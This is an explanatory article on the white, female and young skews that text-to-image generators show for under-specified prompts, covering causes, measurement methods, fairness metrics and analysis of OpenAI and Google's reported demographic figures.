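# Who appears by default in AI-generated images: white, female and young skews that remain after bias mitigation

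## What an image generator fills in when the prompt does not say who is shown

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. The prompt "a portrait of a veterinarian" specifies an occupation and a kind of picture, but not the person's gender, skin tone or age. An ordinary portrait has to show all three, so the generator fills them in.

A prompt that asks for a person without stating gender, race or age is under-specified. One portrait reveals little about how a generator handles such a prompt, but running it a few hundred times shows the generator's default, the mix of people it tends to produce. Before launching its DALL·E 3 generator in 2023, OpenAI found that the default leaned white, female and young. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI's risk document for that release, illustrates this with a prompt for a veterinarian, showing one row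 of images from before the company adjusted the system and one from after.

Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, pointed out that an English sentence can mention a boss without specifying a gender, while a picture of a boss will usually suggest one. Image generators also fill in details such as the texture of a carpet or the food in a breakfast, and most of these additions do no harm. The researchers described two ways to handle unspecified details. A generator can keep the image vague, by drawing a stick figure or a person facing away, or it can return a set of pictures varied enough to cover the possible readings. They thought the second approach more workable in general. For portraits it is close to the only choice, since a view from behind makes a poor portrait. But they left open which possibilities the set should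 cover.

### From the prompt to the picture

Pre-training, in which developers train a model on a huge collection of captioned pictures, does much to determine who appears in its images. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI took these pictures from public and licensed sources. The model learns which visual features go with which words, including associations that no caption states. If most pictures captioned "veterinarian" show young women, the model learns to associate the word with young women as well as with white coats. Hutchinson and colleagues expected models to rely on such correlations whenever a prompt leaves something unspecified.

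Developers also filter the training images, which can unintentionally change who appears by default. OpenAI screened out sexual imagery, and women were heavily over-represented in the images its filters removed. For DALL·E 3, the company loosened its broad filters and relied more on narrow ones, which reduced the model's bias against generating women.

After pre-training, developers often adjust an image generator through preference tuning. People compare pictures and pick the ones they like better. Developers train a second model (a reward model) to predict those choices, then adjust the generator so that its pictures score well. If the raters prefer young faces, perhaps without noticing, the tuned generator can produce more of them.

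In many products, the image model does not receive a request for a veterinarian as the user typed it. In the ChatGPT version of DALL·E 3, the language model GPT-4 expanded short requests into detailed scene descriptions, a step called prompt rewriting. To change who appeared by default, OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions so that the rewritten prompts described more varied people. ChatGPT Images 2.0 adds a thinking mode that uses reasoning and web search to turn a basic prompt into a finished picture, according to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for that product.

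A language model at this stage can also create a skew. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) studied generators in which a language model interprets the prompt under a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer. Removing the system prompt weakened the link to gender in the numerical representation that the image generator works from. They also decoded these representations into text, and the people described there matched the people in the finished pictures in 64% of cases. This moderate agreement suggests that some of the default forms in the language stage, but it leaves plenty of room for the image stage to contribute.

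The image stage comes in two main designs. Diffusion models, which include DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion, generate pictures by removing noise. During training, the developer mixes a picture $z_0$ (usually in compressed form) with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where a larger $t$ means more noise and less picture. A neural network learns to predict the noise from the noisy version, the step number $t$ and the caption. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, with the prompt guiding every prediction. Two runs of the same prompt differ only in their random numbers. For a prompt such as "a veterinarian", those numbers determine whether a given picture shows a man or a woman, with probabilities set by the trained network.

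Researchers have begun to find where in a diffusion model these unstated details are filled in. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, generated pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a person", labelled each one with a classifier, and checked which layers' activity predicted the label. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the best predictors of gender were mostly self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another. The cross-attention layers, where the prompt's text enters, predicted it less well, which makes sense because the prompt didn't specify gender. Different details also settle at different times. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about the final picture from the internal activity of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. By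 step 6 of 28 it could already describe much of the layout and lighting, while its answers on clothing, hair and colour improved a good deal over later steps. A developer can therefore intervene partway through generation to change the default, as Zaleska and colleagues did by adjusting the activity in a few layers.

Autoregressive models build a picture the way a language model builds a sentence, one small piece after another. For each piece, the network gives a probability to every candidate, based on the prompt $c$ and all the pieces so far, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of the whole picture is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, $p(x \mid c) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, c)$. These random picks make pictures from the same prompt differ, as the starting noise does in diffusion, and an early piece that looks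 like part of a beard makes a bearded face likely. OpenAI switched to this design in March 2025, and its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator built into the model behind ChatGPT. That model uses a single network for text, sound and images, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), so the people it shows by default can reflect associations from text as well as from pictures.

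In the last step, output filtering, classifiers check the finished picture and may block it. A filter that rejected pictures of women more often than pictures of men would change the mix that reaches users, but it could not add people the generator never draws.

### What "safety tuning" covers

Developers and commentators use "safety" for several of these steps, and the steps have quite different aims.

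Recent safety documents mostly describe the blocking of harmful content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports tests with prompts designed to produce sexual, hateful, violent or otherwise forbidden pictures. A forbidden picture got through in 1.09% of cases with the more detailed of the two new models, compared with 1.64% with the previous version. Neither this card nor the one for Images 2.0 reports who appears when a prompt doesn't specify. The blocking system would also miss a skew that exists only across a batch of pictures, because it checks one request and one picture at a time. If a hundred portraits of veterinarians all showed a white man of about thirty, they would all pass, since no single portrait breaks a rule.

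Preference tuning does not usually reward variety either. A rater picks the better of two portraits, and the usual score does not measure how much a hundred portraits differ from one another. The tuning may greatly change who appears by default, in one direction or another, but only as a side effect.

Only measures that aim at demographic variety target the skew. OpenAI rewrote DALL·E 3 prompts for this purpose, and in 2025 it planned to add more diverse examples to post-training. In its 2025 addendum, OpenAI discusses this work under "Bias", separately from the refusals and blocks it calls its safety stack. A generator can therefore go through extensive safety tuning and still draw nearly everyone white and young, because most of that tuning was for other purposes.

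### Skewed compared with what?

A default is a count of who appears. It can be called skewed only by comparison with some other mix, the reference distribution.

A batch of veterinarian portraits would fully meet a standard of equal shares if half the people were women and the faces were divided evenly among the seven race groups that OpenAI uses in its tests: white, Black, East Asian, Indian, Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian.

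Compared with the American workforce, the batch has too few women, by 17 percentage points, and far too few white people, who make up 14% of it. Data USA's *Veterinarians*, a page on a website that compiles public statistics, reports that 67.2% of veterinarians were women in 2024. The site's page on the wider industry, *Veterinary services*, gives a white share of 79.2%, though that figure covers everyone who works in the industry, not only veterinarians.

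Comparing the batch with the world population produces a different result again. The gender split is about right, since the world has almost equal numbers of men and women. But South Asians are underrepresented, making up roughly a quarter of all people and only one in seven of the portraits.

There are good arguments for each of these references. Equal shares keep existing inequalities out of the pictures, and they need no statistics, which matters for prompts like "a happy person" that no labour survey covers. Many researchers use them, including Park and colleagues, and so does *EmergencyBias* (2026), a test of seven recent generators. Their weakness is that they depend on how researchers define the groups. Zaleska and colleagues sort faces into four race groups and OpenAI uses seven, so the "equal" white share is 25% in one scheme and 14% in the other. Zaleska and colleagues also use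 three age groups, 0–19, 20–59 and 60 and over, and equal shares of those would make a third of the veterinarians in the pictures children or teenagers.

The case for workforce figures is accuracy, since a textbook picture of a profession should arguably look like the profession. Unlike equal shares, they can also show when a generator exaggerates a real imbalance, for instance by making 95% of veterinarians women when the true figure is 67%. But the figures describe only one country and carry forward its history of exclusion, and for some prompts real-world statistics would be a terrible guide. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, declined to use arrest records as a target for "a person with a criminal record", because those records reflect policing patterns.

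Using the world population as the baseline suits a product with users everywhere, because it makes no single country the norm. But the world population doesn't match the staff of any actual veterinary clinic, and copying it exactly would make about a quarter of the veterinarians in the images younger than fifteen. Anyone who uses this baseline therefore has to choose how to adjust it.

Nizam and Davis conclude that every target is a value judgement and that no single one suits all contexts. They propose having the user declare a target, such as equal shares or published statistics, and then measuring how far the pictures depart from it. They admit that a user could declare an exclusionary target and that the statistics may be wrong, since a language model looks them up. In their example for "doctor", it returned 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian and 5.8% Black. OpenAI similarly wrote in 2023 that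 its chosen mix might match no particular culture or region. In 2025 it wrote that its data did not point to one "correct" balance and that it eventually aimed to fit results to each user's location.

As a rule for research this seems right to me-free observers and companies alike: name the reference, then measure.

[Correction to the sentence just above, which came out garbled. It should read: "As a rule for research this is sound: name the reference, then measure." The section continues from there.]

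It does not determine what a company should ship, because most users will never declare a target and the generator has to draw somebody. The choice of reference also matters less in some cases than in others. A generator that made 95% of its veterinarians white would show too many white people by all three references. One that made 60% of them women would show too many women compared with an even split and too few compared with the American workforce.

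Which people do current image generators over-represent, and compared with what baseline? Why does the skew remain after developers try to remove it? When developers push the mix of people towards a target, do the images still show what the user asked for?

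## How researchers measure who appears in generated images

Researchers audit a generator to find out which groups it over-represents. They choose prompts, run each one many times, label the people in the images, compare the labels with a reference distribution, and estimate how much chance could have changed the result. Each step involves choices, and a careless one can change the result by more than the difference between two models.

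### Prompts and samples

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change who appears in the images. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested two commercial generators with four phrases that most people would treat as interchangeable ("a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone"). With OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, the share of men ranged from 27.5% for "someone" to 99.2% for "a human being". Two audits that each used one of those two phrases would have reported opposite gender defaults for the same model. To account for the effect of wording, *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) put each of its 20 occupations into five differently worded prompts, such as "a headshot of a {occupation}".

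The prompt also has to produce a visible face. Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues (2026), in *T2I-BiasBench*, prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 with "a doctor performing surgery in a hospital" and got very low gender-bias scores. They credit the surgical masks and gowns, and describe covering people up as a way to reduce bias. This seems more like a failure of measurement, since a mask only makes the surgeon's gender harder to label.

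The number of images a study needs depends on its question. Balestri ran each prompt 400 times per model. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, ran 75 different prompts once each per model. Running each prompt once can estimate the average share of men across many professions, but it can't show whether a model generates a man every time for a particular profession.

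Some prompts produce no picture, or one that researchers can't use. In Contreras's test, one Amazon model refused nine of the 75 prompts, mostly ones about authority figures, so its average excludes those professions. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, replaced every picture in which their software found no face. They rejected fewer than 2% of neutral portraits, but 29% of one model's pictures of "a fearful person", often because hands covered the face.

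### Labelling the people, and how often the labels are wrong

A label on a generated image records a perceived attribute, such as the gender or ancestry a face suggests to a classifier or human coder, because the person pictured does not exist. Researchers can check a labeller by testing it on photographs of real people, on generated images whose prompts stated the attributes, or on a sample that a person also labels.

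Wei and colleagues used FairFace, a classifier trained on a racially balanced set of face photographs, and tested it first on real faces. It was 90% accurate for race, using four broad groups, and 73% accurate for age across three test sets. On the set without children or teenagers, it reached 86% for age, and it mostly confused neighbouring age bands. They then tested it on faces generated from prompts such as "a photorealistic portrait of a young Asian female". It labelled gender almost perfectly and mislabelled at most 2% of Asian faces as white. It was worse at recognising white faces, labelling only 70% as white when the prompt specified a happy white person. This error alone would make white shares look too low, although Latino faces mislabelled as white would have the opposite effect.

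*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compares DeepFace, a free software library for analysing faces, with FairFace and with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a description. DeepFace made more mistakes than the other two on pictures generated from prompts such as "a group of three Black women". Gupta and Brown ran a simpler check of DeepFace, in which one of them labelled 50 of their pictures by hand and agreed with the software on 48. With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 86% to 99%.

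A newer method is to show the picture to a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, and ask it a question. Contreras asked such a model whether the person was a man, and one human rater agreed with its answer on 135 of 140 pictures. Most disagreements involved ambiguous pictures, such as those with an obscured face, where the human was more willing to guess. Jaiswal and colleagues instead had ChatGPT-5 write a caption for each picture, then used a program to search the captions for words such as "woman" or "Asian". This method counts only what the captions mention, so the counts will be inaccurate if captions name a person's ethnicity more often when the person is not white.

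| Labeller | Tested on | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Real photographs | 97% | 90% | 73% |
| FairFace | Generated groups | 99.7% | 95.7% | – |
| CLIP | Generated groups | 99.9% | 95.3% | – |
| DeepFace | Generated groups | 92.7% | 87.7% | – |
| DeepFace | 50 generated pictures, one human check | 96% | – | – |
| Vision-language judge | 140 generated pictures, one human check | 96.4% | – | – |

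Tests on images generated from prompts that name a group probably overstate the tools' accuracy. A prompt for a Black woman tends to produce someone who is easy to label as one, but an audit has to label whoever appears when the prompt doesn't specify race or gender.

The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. Suppose a labeller takes a fraction $a$ of women for men and a fraction $b$ of men for women. If the true share of men is $m$, the audit will report

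$$m' = m(1-b) + (1-m)a.$$

When $a$ and $b$ are equal, the reported share moves towards 50%, which hides part of the skew. One-sided errors can create a skew where there was none. DeepFace's error rate for gender is 7.3%. In the worst case, where half the people in the test were women and every error labelled a woman as a man, DeepFace would mislabel 14.6% of women, and an evenly split batch would look 57% male. Gupta and Brown report 57.6% men for historically female occupations, so labelling error could in principle account for that male majority, however small its p-value. Labelling error matters much less for their overall figure of 76.4% men, which would fall only to about 72% in the same worst case.

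### Labels that a face cannot settle

Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern are the least reliable race labels, and a better classifier might not help much because people confuse these groups too. Wei and colleagues showed 300 generated faces to 19 people and asked for their first impression. The raters' labels matched the prompt for 97% of Black faces, 96% of Asian faces and 89% of white faces. But they labelled Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern, and they split Latino faces almost evenly between Latino and Middle Eastern.

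The researchers found the same pattern inside FairFace, which turns each face into a list of numbers before labelling it. They measured the distance between the average positions of two groups and divided it by the typical spread within those groups. This ratio was between 6 and 7 among white, Black and Asian faces. It was below 0.5 among Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces, so these three groups largely overlapped.

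The categories cause part of the trouble. "Latino" refers to a connection with Latin America, whose people have ancestors from several continents, so no single look goes with the word. Some generators also draw faces for "Indian" prompts that closely resemble their Latino ones. Researchers then treat the prompt as the correct label, even though the face doesn't show it.

Wei and colleagues responded by merging the three groups into "Others". This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but their audit can't detect when a generator draws Latinos but never Indians. OpenAI keeps the groups separate in its own reports, so a difference of a few percentage points there between Latino and Middle Eastern people deserves little weight.

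FairFace and DeepFace have only two gender outputs, so they label every androgynous face as male or female. A generator that often draws androgynous faces could therefore get the same score as one that never does. These tools also cannot measure how a generator depicts non-binary people, because being non-binary is an identity and has no standard appearance. Wei and colleagues suggest designing audits with non-binary people rather than using a classifier with a third output.

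### Measuring skin tone

Skin tone avoids some of these problems because software can measure colour directly. But lighting changes the colour of skin in a picture, and image generators often produce golden light. Balestri's method tries to remove the effect of lighting before measuring skin tone. The software evens out the contrast, then blends the result equally with the original to avoid exaggerating texture. Next, it treats the brightest background pixels as white and shifts the colours of the whole picture to match. This correction goes wrong if those pixels aren't meant to be white, for example if they show an orange lamp.

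Next, the software locates 468 points on the face and uses them to mark out the skin. It removes the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth, and extends the area up the forehead. It sorts the remaining pixels into four clusters of similar colour. Starting with the largest, it adds clusters until they cover at least 36% of the skin, then averages them. Shiny spots and deep shadows mostly end up in the smaller clusters, which the average excludes.

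The result is a point in CIELAB, a colour space with one axis for lightness ($L^*$), one running from green to red ($a^*$) and one from blue to yellow ($b^*$). Its designers spaced the colours so that equal distances look about equally different to the eye. The basic distance between two colours is

$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2 + (\Delta a^*)^2 + (\Delta b^*)^2}.$$

Balestri used CIEDE2000, a refined version of this formula, to find the nearest swatch on a skin-tone scale.

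The Fitzpatrick scale has six types and comes from dermatology, where doctors used it to describe how patients, most of them white, burned or tanned. It therefore distinguishes light skin tones more finely than dark ones. The Monk scale has ten tones, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), and its creator designed it to cover the full range of human skin tones. *Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026) uses the Monk scale for that reason. Researchers still have to choose where to divide "light" from "dark". Maurya and colleagues count tones 1 to 5 as light when they split the scale in two, but only 1 to 3 when they split it in three.

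The researchers asked vision-language models to pick the skin tone instead of measuring pixels. They tested the models on photographs of 19 real people whose skin tones were on record. GPT-5 mini was off by an average of 0.93 steps. Sixty volunteers, recruited through QR codes at a Munich university, were off by 1.46 steps, and even the best of them did worse than the model. The volunteers had no training, however, so doing better than them is a low standard. The model's error may also be larger on generated faces, since the test used only real photographs.

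Make-up distorts skin-tone measurements, and lighting correction can't fix this. Balestri noticed that the generators often gave women blush and warm contouring on the cheeks, which lie inside the measured area. This reddens the average colour and makes the measured skin tone darker. Men got less make-up and often cooler light. A model that draws mostly women can therefore seem to draw darker-skinned people, and in Balestri's data the model with far more women did have the darker average.

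When Maurya and colleagues added "without makeup", a neutral expression and a plain background to their prompts, the average skin tone came out 0.24 to 0.30 of a step lighter. Make-up may account for only part of that difference, because several things changed at once. Balestri's two models differed by more than 1.6 steps for the prompt "a person", which seems too large a gap for make-up alone to explain.

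### Turning labels into scores

The simplest score compares a generator with the workforce. Gupta and Brown subtract the real percentage of women in an occupation from the percentage in the pictures:

$$G = w_{\text{pictures}} - w_{\text{workforce}}.$$

If women make up 74% of teachers but 17% of the teachers in generated images, the gap is −57 percentage points. The hard part is finding the right workforce figure. American statistics have no category for "cleaner", but they list janitors, about 29% of whom are women, and housekeeping cleaners, about 89% of whom are women. Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. If 20% of the cleaners a generator produces are women, the gap is −26 points by that average, but −9 if "cleaner" in the prompt means a janitor and −69 if it means a housekeeper.

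For attributes with more than two groups, researchers need to compare whole distributions. Let $p_j$ be the share of group $j$ in the pictures and $q_j$ its share in the reference, with $k$ groups in all. Total variation distance adds up the differences and halves the sum:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{k} |p_j - q_j|.$$

It runs from 0 to 1 and is the fraction of pictures that would have to show someone from a different group for the mix to match the reference. For a 79/21 gender split compared with a 50/50 reference, it is 0.29.

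Kullback-Leibler divergence works with ratios instead:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log_2 \frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

Kullback-Leibler divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Jaiswal and colleagues put the generated images first and equal shares second, which gives 0.26 for the 79/21 split and can never exceed $\log_2 k$ for $k$ groups. Wei and colleagues put the world population first, so the divergence becomes infinite if a generator leaves out a group entirely. One of their eight models produced no Black faces in a thousand images. They therefore also report total variation distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and stays between 0 and 1.

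Normalised Shannon entropy needs no separate reference, because equal shares are built into it:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log_2 p_j.$$

The score is 0 when everyone belongs to one group and 1 when all groups are equally common. It doesn't depend on which group is more common, so a set of images with 79% men gets the same score as one with 79% women.

The last common measure is heterogeneous output frequency, the share of prompts that produce more than one value of an attribute. With $M$ prompts,

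$$F = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} h_i,$$

where $h_i$ is 1 if the pictures for prompt $i$ include at least two groups and 0 if they don't. OpenAI makes 20 pictures per prompt for this measure.

### Two calculations that change how the scores read

In 2025 OpenAI reported that its GPT-4o image generator produced 79% men and 21% women for prompts about individuals. Those shares give an entropy of 0.74, but OpenAI reported 0.27 for the same model and prompts.

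OpenAI does not explain the difference, but it probably calculated the entropy for each prompt separately and then averaged the results. Suppose a generator draws only men for "a firefighter" and only women for "a nurse", with the same number of pictures for each. The pooled pictures are half men and half women, with an entropy of 1, but each prompt has an entropy of 0, so the average is also 0. When every prompt has the same number of pictures, the average can never be higher than the pooled entropy. Consistent with this, all twelve entropy figures in OpenAI's document, for gender, race and skin tone, are lower than the pooled shares would give.

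Another of OpenAI's numbers also fits this inference. Only 46% of its prompts about individuals produced both genders, so the other 54% had an entropy of 0. For the overall average to be 0.27, the mixed prompts would have to average about 0.59, which corresponds to a plausible split of roughly 86 to 14. If the inference is right, the low score mainly reflects a generator that produces mostly one gender for each prompt, and it isn't comparable with an entropy that another audit calculated from pooled pictures.

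Heterogeneous output frequency can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a prompt yields a woman 5% of the time. The chance that 20 pictures include both genders is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} - 0.05^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

This prompt would count as heterogeneous in about 64% of such sets, although 19 out of 20 people are men. With 100 pictures, the chance rises above 99%. The measure can show that a generator produces more than one group, but it is a poor measure of balance, and results from two audits are comparable only if both use the same number of pictures per prompt.

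This measure is also very sensitive to labelling errors. If a generator drew only men and a labeller made independent errors in 3% of cases, FairFace's error rate for gender on real photographs, 46% of sets of 20 images would contain at least one man mislabelled as a woman. OpenAI's own figure is also 46%. Errors at that rate could not produce 21% women, so they can't explain OpenAI's whole result, but they might explain some of its mixed prompts.

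### How much could be chance

For a share $p$ measured on $n$ independent pictures, the usual 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Near an even split, the margin is 22 percentage points either way with 20 pictures, 10 points with 100 and 3 points with 1,000. Jaiswal and colleagues made 100 pictures per prompt with their open models but only 15 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, their baseline, so its margin is 25 points.

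Small samples can also make a fair generator look skewed. If a model draws men and women with equal probability, sets of 20 pictures will show an average total variation distance of about 0.09 from equal shares. The same problem affects Gupta and Brown's measure of sensitivity to wording, the standard deviation of the male share across their five sentences. Model averages ranged from 9.6 to 13.3 points. With 20 independent pictures per sentence, chance alone would produce about 11 points for an occupation near an even split, and less for one with a more uneven split. Gupta and Brown reused the same random starting points for every sentence, which may have reduced the noise, but much of the measured sensitivity could still be due to chance.

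Wei and colleagues used the bootstrap for scores without a simple formula. They repeatedly resampled their pictures with replacement, recalculated the score each time and took the range that held 95% of the results. Almost all of their ranges for total variation distance were narrower than 0.03. Gupta and Brown ran ten statistical tests and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that count as significant. Nine of the ten results remained significant after the correction.

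Chance affects counts of intersectional groups, such as young Black women, the most because each group has so few pictures. Wei and colleagues multiply a model's shares of young, female and Black faces to calculate how many young Black women it would generate if these attributes were independent. For FLUX, this gives 25 in 1,000 pictures. They counted 19, a shortfall that could easily be due to chance. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they expected 23 and counted 6, a shortfall that chance would hardly ever produce.

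These margins apply only to the prompts in an audit. Gupta and Brown's 8,000 pictures cover only 20 occupations, and pictures of the same occupation resemble one another. Researchers who generated more pictures of firefighters would narrow the margin for firefighters but learn nothing about accountants.

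## What developers have reported about their own image models

Before launching DALL·E 3 in October 2023, OpenAI ran an alpha trial with a small number of ChatGPT users and some trusted Discord users, who made more than 100,000 requests. OpenAI reported in the model's system card that the people in the images were mostly white, young and female. The company also noticed a tendency towards a Western point of view, and wrote that the previous model, DALL·E 2, had similar biases.

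OpenAI responded by having ChatGPT write more varied people into the prompts. It then tested those prompts more than the pictures, checking whether ChatGPT added gender and race where it should, and in what proportions. The system card charts who appeared in the alpha trial but has only sample pictures for the adjusted system, so readers can't tell how much the mix of people changed. OpenAI wrote that bias was still an issue "both with and without mitigations".

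One of its examples suggests that a default can also depend on who else is in the picture. The prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist and specified a race only for the man. The violinist tended to look Asian when the man was Asian, but her appearance didn't follow his when he was African.

### OpenAI's 2025 comparison of DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o

In March 2025 OpenAI introduced the image generator built into GPT-4o, and in the addendum to that model's system card it compared the new generator with DALL·E 3. The company used under-specified prompts of two kinds. Some asked for one person, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and others asked for a group, such as three construction workers. It ran each prompt 20 times and labelled the results automatically. These are the shares that OpenAI reported:

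| Perceived attribute | DALL·E 3, one person | GPT-4o, one person | DALL·E 3, groups | GPT-4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| Female | 14% | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
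| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Medium skin | 10% | 29% | 9% | 24% |
| Dark skin | 0% | 12% | 3% | 15% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o both drew mostly men, white people and people with light skin, whether the image showed one person or a group. GPT-4o's skews were smaller, and it improved most on race and skin tone. For the seven race groups to have equal shares in images of one person, 76% of the people DALL·E 3 drew would have to belong to a different group, compared with 57% for GPT-4o, which is still a large skew.

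East Asians fell from 7% to 2% of people shown alone and from 13% to 4% of people shown in groups, while Southeast Asians stayed at 0%. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o showed less bias than DALL·E 3 on all of its metrics. This is true of OpenAI's two preferred scores, entropy and heterogeneous output frequency, but neither depends on which groups appear, so both could rise while East Asians became rarer.

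The fall is probably not a labelling error. OpenAI cites FairFace for its race groups, and Wei and colleagues found that FairFace separates Asian faces well from white and Black ones. But it confuses Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another, so the combined share of those three groups is more reliable than their separate shares. That combined share rose from 3% to 12% of single people.

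The gain for Black people may not extend equally to those with dark skin. In GPT-4o's images of one person, 19% of the people were Black, but only 12% had dark skin and almost none had very dark skin. If OpenAI labelled race and skin tone in the same images, about a third or more of the Black people had medium or light skin. The model may overrepresent lighter-skinned Black people, but the way OpenAI grouped skin tones may also contribute to the result. It based its classes on the ten-tone Monk scale but did not publish which tones belong to each class.

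OpenAI expected the overall shares to be less useful than its scores for how much the people varied within each prompt:

| Measure | DALL·E 3, one person | GPT-4o, one person | DALL·E 3, groups | GPT-4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with more than one gender | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| Prompts with more than one race | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |
| Prompts with more than one skin tone | 61% | 96% | 89% | 100% |
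| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Race entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Skin-tone entropy | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

In images of one person, gender depended heavily on the prompt. If GPT-4o had a 21% chance of drawing a woman whatever the prompt, about 99% of prompts would have produced both genders in 20 tries, but only 46% did. For DALL·E 3, the same calculation gives 95%, but the actual figure was 35%. The women must therefore have come disproportionately from certain prompts, but OpenAI didn't publish results by prompt that would show which ones.

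The group results look much more balanced, partly because a picture of three people offers three chances to include a woman. OpenAI did not say whether it counted each person or each picture. DALL·E 3's gender shares for groups add up to only 96%, although OpenAI wrote that it had scaled all its numbers to total 100%. Men are the majority however the missing 4% is assigned.

A bigger gap is that OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts. If a generator draws the same gender nearly every time for a given prompt, 20 pictures give little more information about gender than one. In the extreme case, where every prompt produces only one gender, GPT-4o's figure of 79% men would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points with 50 prompts and about 4 points with 500. The 7-point improvement over DALL·E 3 is therefore uncertain, although running both models on the same prompts would remove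 some of the noise. The 23-point fall in the white share is much harder to attribute to chance.

OpenAI did not measure age in 2025, so its GPT-4o addendum can't show whether the people in that model's images were still as young as those in the DALL·E 3 alpha trial.

### Why DALL·E 3 was mostly female in 2023 and 86% male in 2025

OpenAI twice found that DALL·E 3 shows white people by default. The two results had opposite gender skews, and the company didn't comment on the reversal.

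The best-documented difference between the 2023 and 2025 findings is in the prompts. The 2023 finding describes images that alpha users requested. Users often specify what they want, so some will have asked for a woman. In 2025 OpenAI used only prompts that did not specify the person's attributes, and two of its three published examples are occupations.

However, requests for women would have had to be very common to explain the whole reversal. If the alpha version drew 14% women when the prompt didn't specify gender, as DALL·E 3 did in 2025, at least 42% of its pictures of people would have had to come from prompts that asked for a woman for women to reach a majority overall. That is possible, but OpenAI described the skew as DALL·E 3's behaviour "by default", which suggests it didn't think user requests alone explained it.

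The open prompts probably differed too. Someone trying out a new image generator may ask for a café scene or a fantasy portrait, and these could have different defaults from "a doctor". Outside evidence makes this more plausible. *INFELM* (2025), which compared large text-to-image models two months before the addendum, ranks DALL·E 3 best on gender fairness and describes its gender representation as "OK", though its skin tones were still polarised. That rating would be surprising if DALL·E 3 had drawn men 86% of the time for INFELM's prompts. Balestri also found, with a later OpenAI model, that changing a prompt's wording was enough to turn a female majority into a male one.

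The alpha users also had a different system, an early prototype. In 2025 OpenAI tested DALL·E 3 as a tool that a chat model calls, and the chat model may have added a gender to the prompt before passing it on. OpenAI didn't publish the rewritten prompts or name the chat model, so readers can't tell how much this contributed.

Mitigation alone is a poor explanation for the 14% share of women. OpenAI observed the female majority before it tuned ChatGPT to describe more varied people, so successful tuning would have brought the share of women down towards half, not far below it. Mitigation also poorly explains the race figures. If ChatGPT's prompts had described people of many backgrounds, the images should not have shown 90% white people and almost no Black people. Either the 2023 adjustment was no longer in force when OpenAI ran the comparison, or it had very little effect on these prompts.

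Differences in counting and labelling matter less. In the alpha data, OpenAI counted a picture with several people only once per attribute, so a crowd of men would count no more than a portrait of one woman. This could raise the female share, but it makes no difference in pictures of one person, where the 2025 male majority was largest. OpenAI cites FairFace in both documents, and labelling errors of a few per cent couldn't reverse a majority this large.

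The prompts are the most likely main cause, though changes to the system may have contributed. The word "female" in the 2023 description is best read as describing the pictures early users made, not those DALL·E 3 drew for the prompts OpenAI chose in 2025.

### Google's figures for Imagen

Google published demographic results for its image generator in August 2024, about seven months before OpenAI's addendum. The technical report *Imagen 3* (2024) compares the model with its predecessor, Imagen 2, in two tests. For one, the development team used generic prompts for people. For the other, a separate team, which keeps its test data from the developers, generated 100 images for each of 140 professions, or 14,000 per model.

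| Perceived attribute | Imagen 2, generic | Imagen 3, generic | Imagen 2, professions | Imagen 3, professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 32.7% | 37.5% | 30% | 36% |
| Monk tones 1–3 | 69.2% | 63.6% | 71% | 59% |
| Monk tones 4–6 | 21.9% | 18.1% | 24% | 27% |
| Monk tones 7–8 | 8.1% | 16.7% | 5% | 13% |
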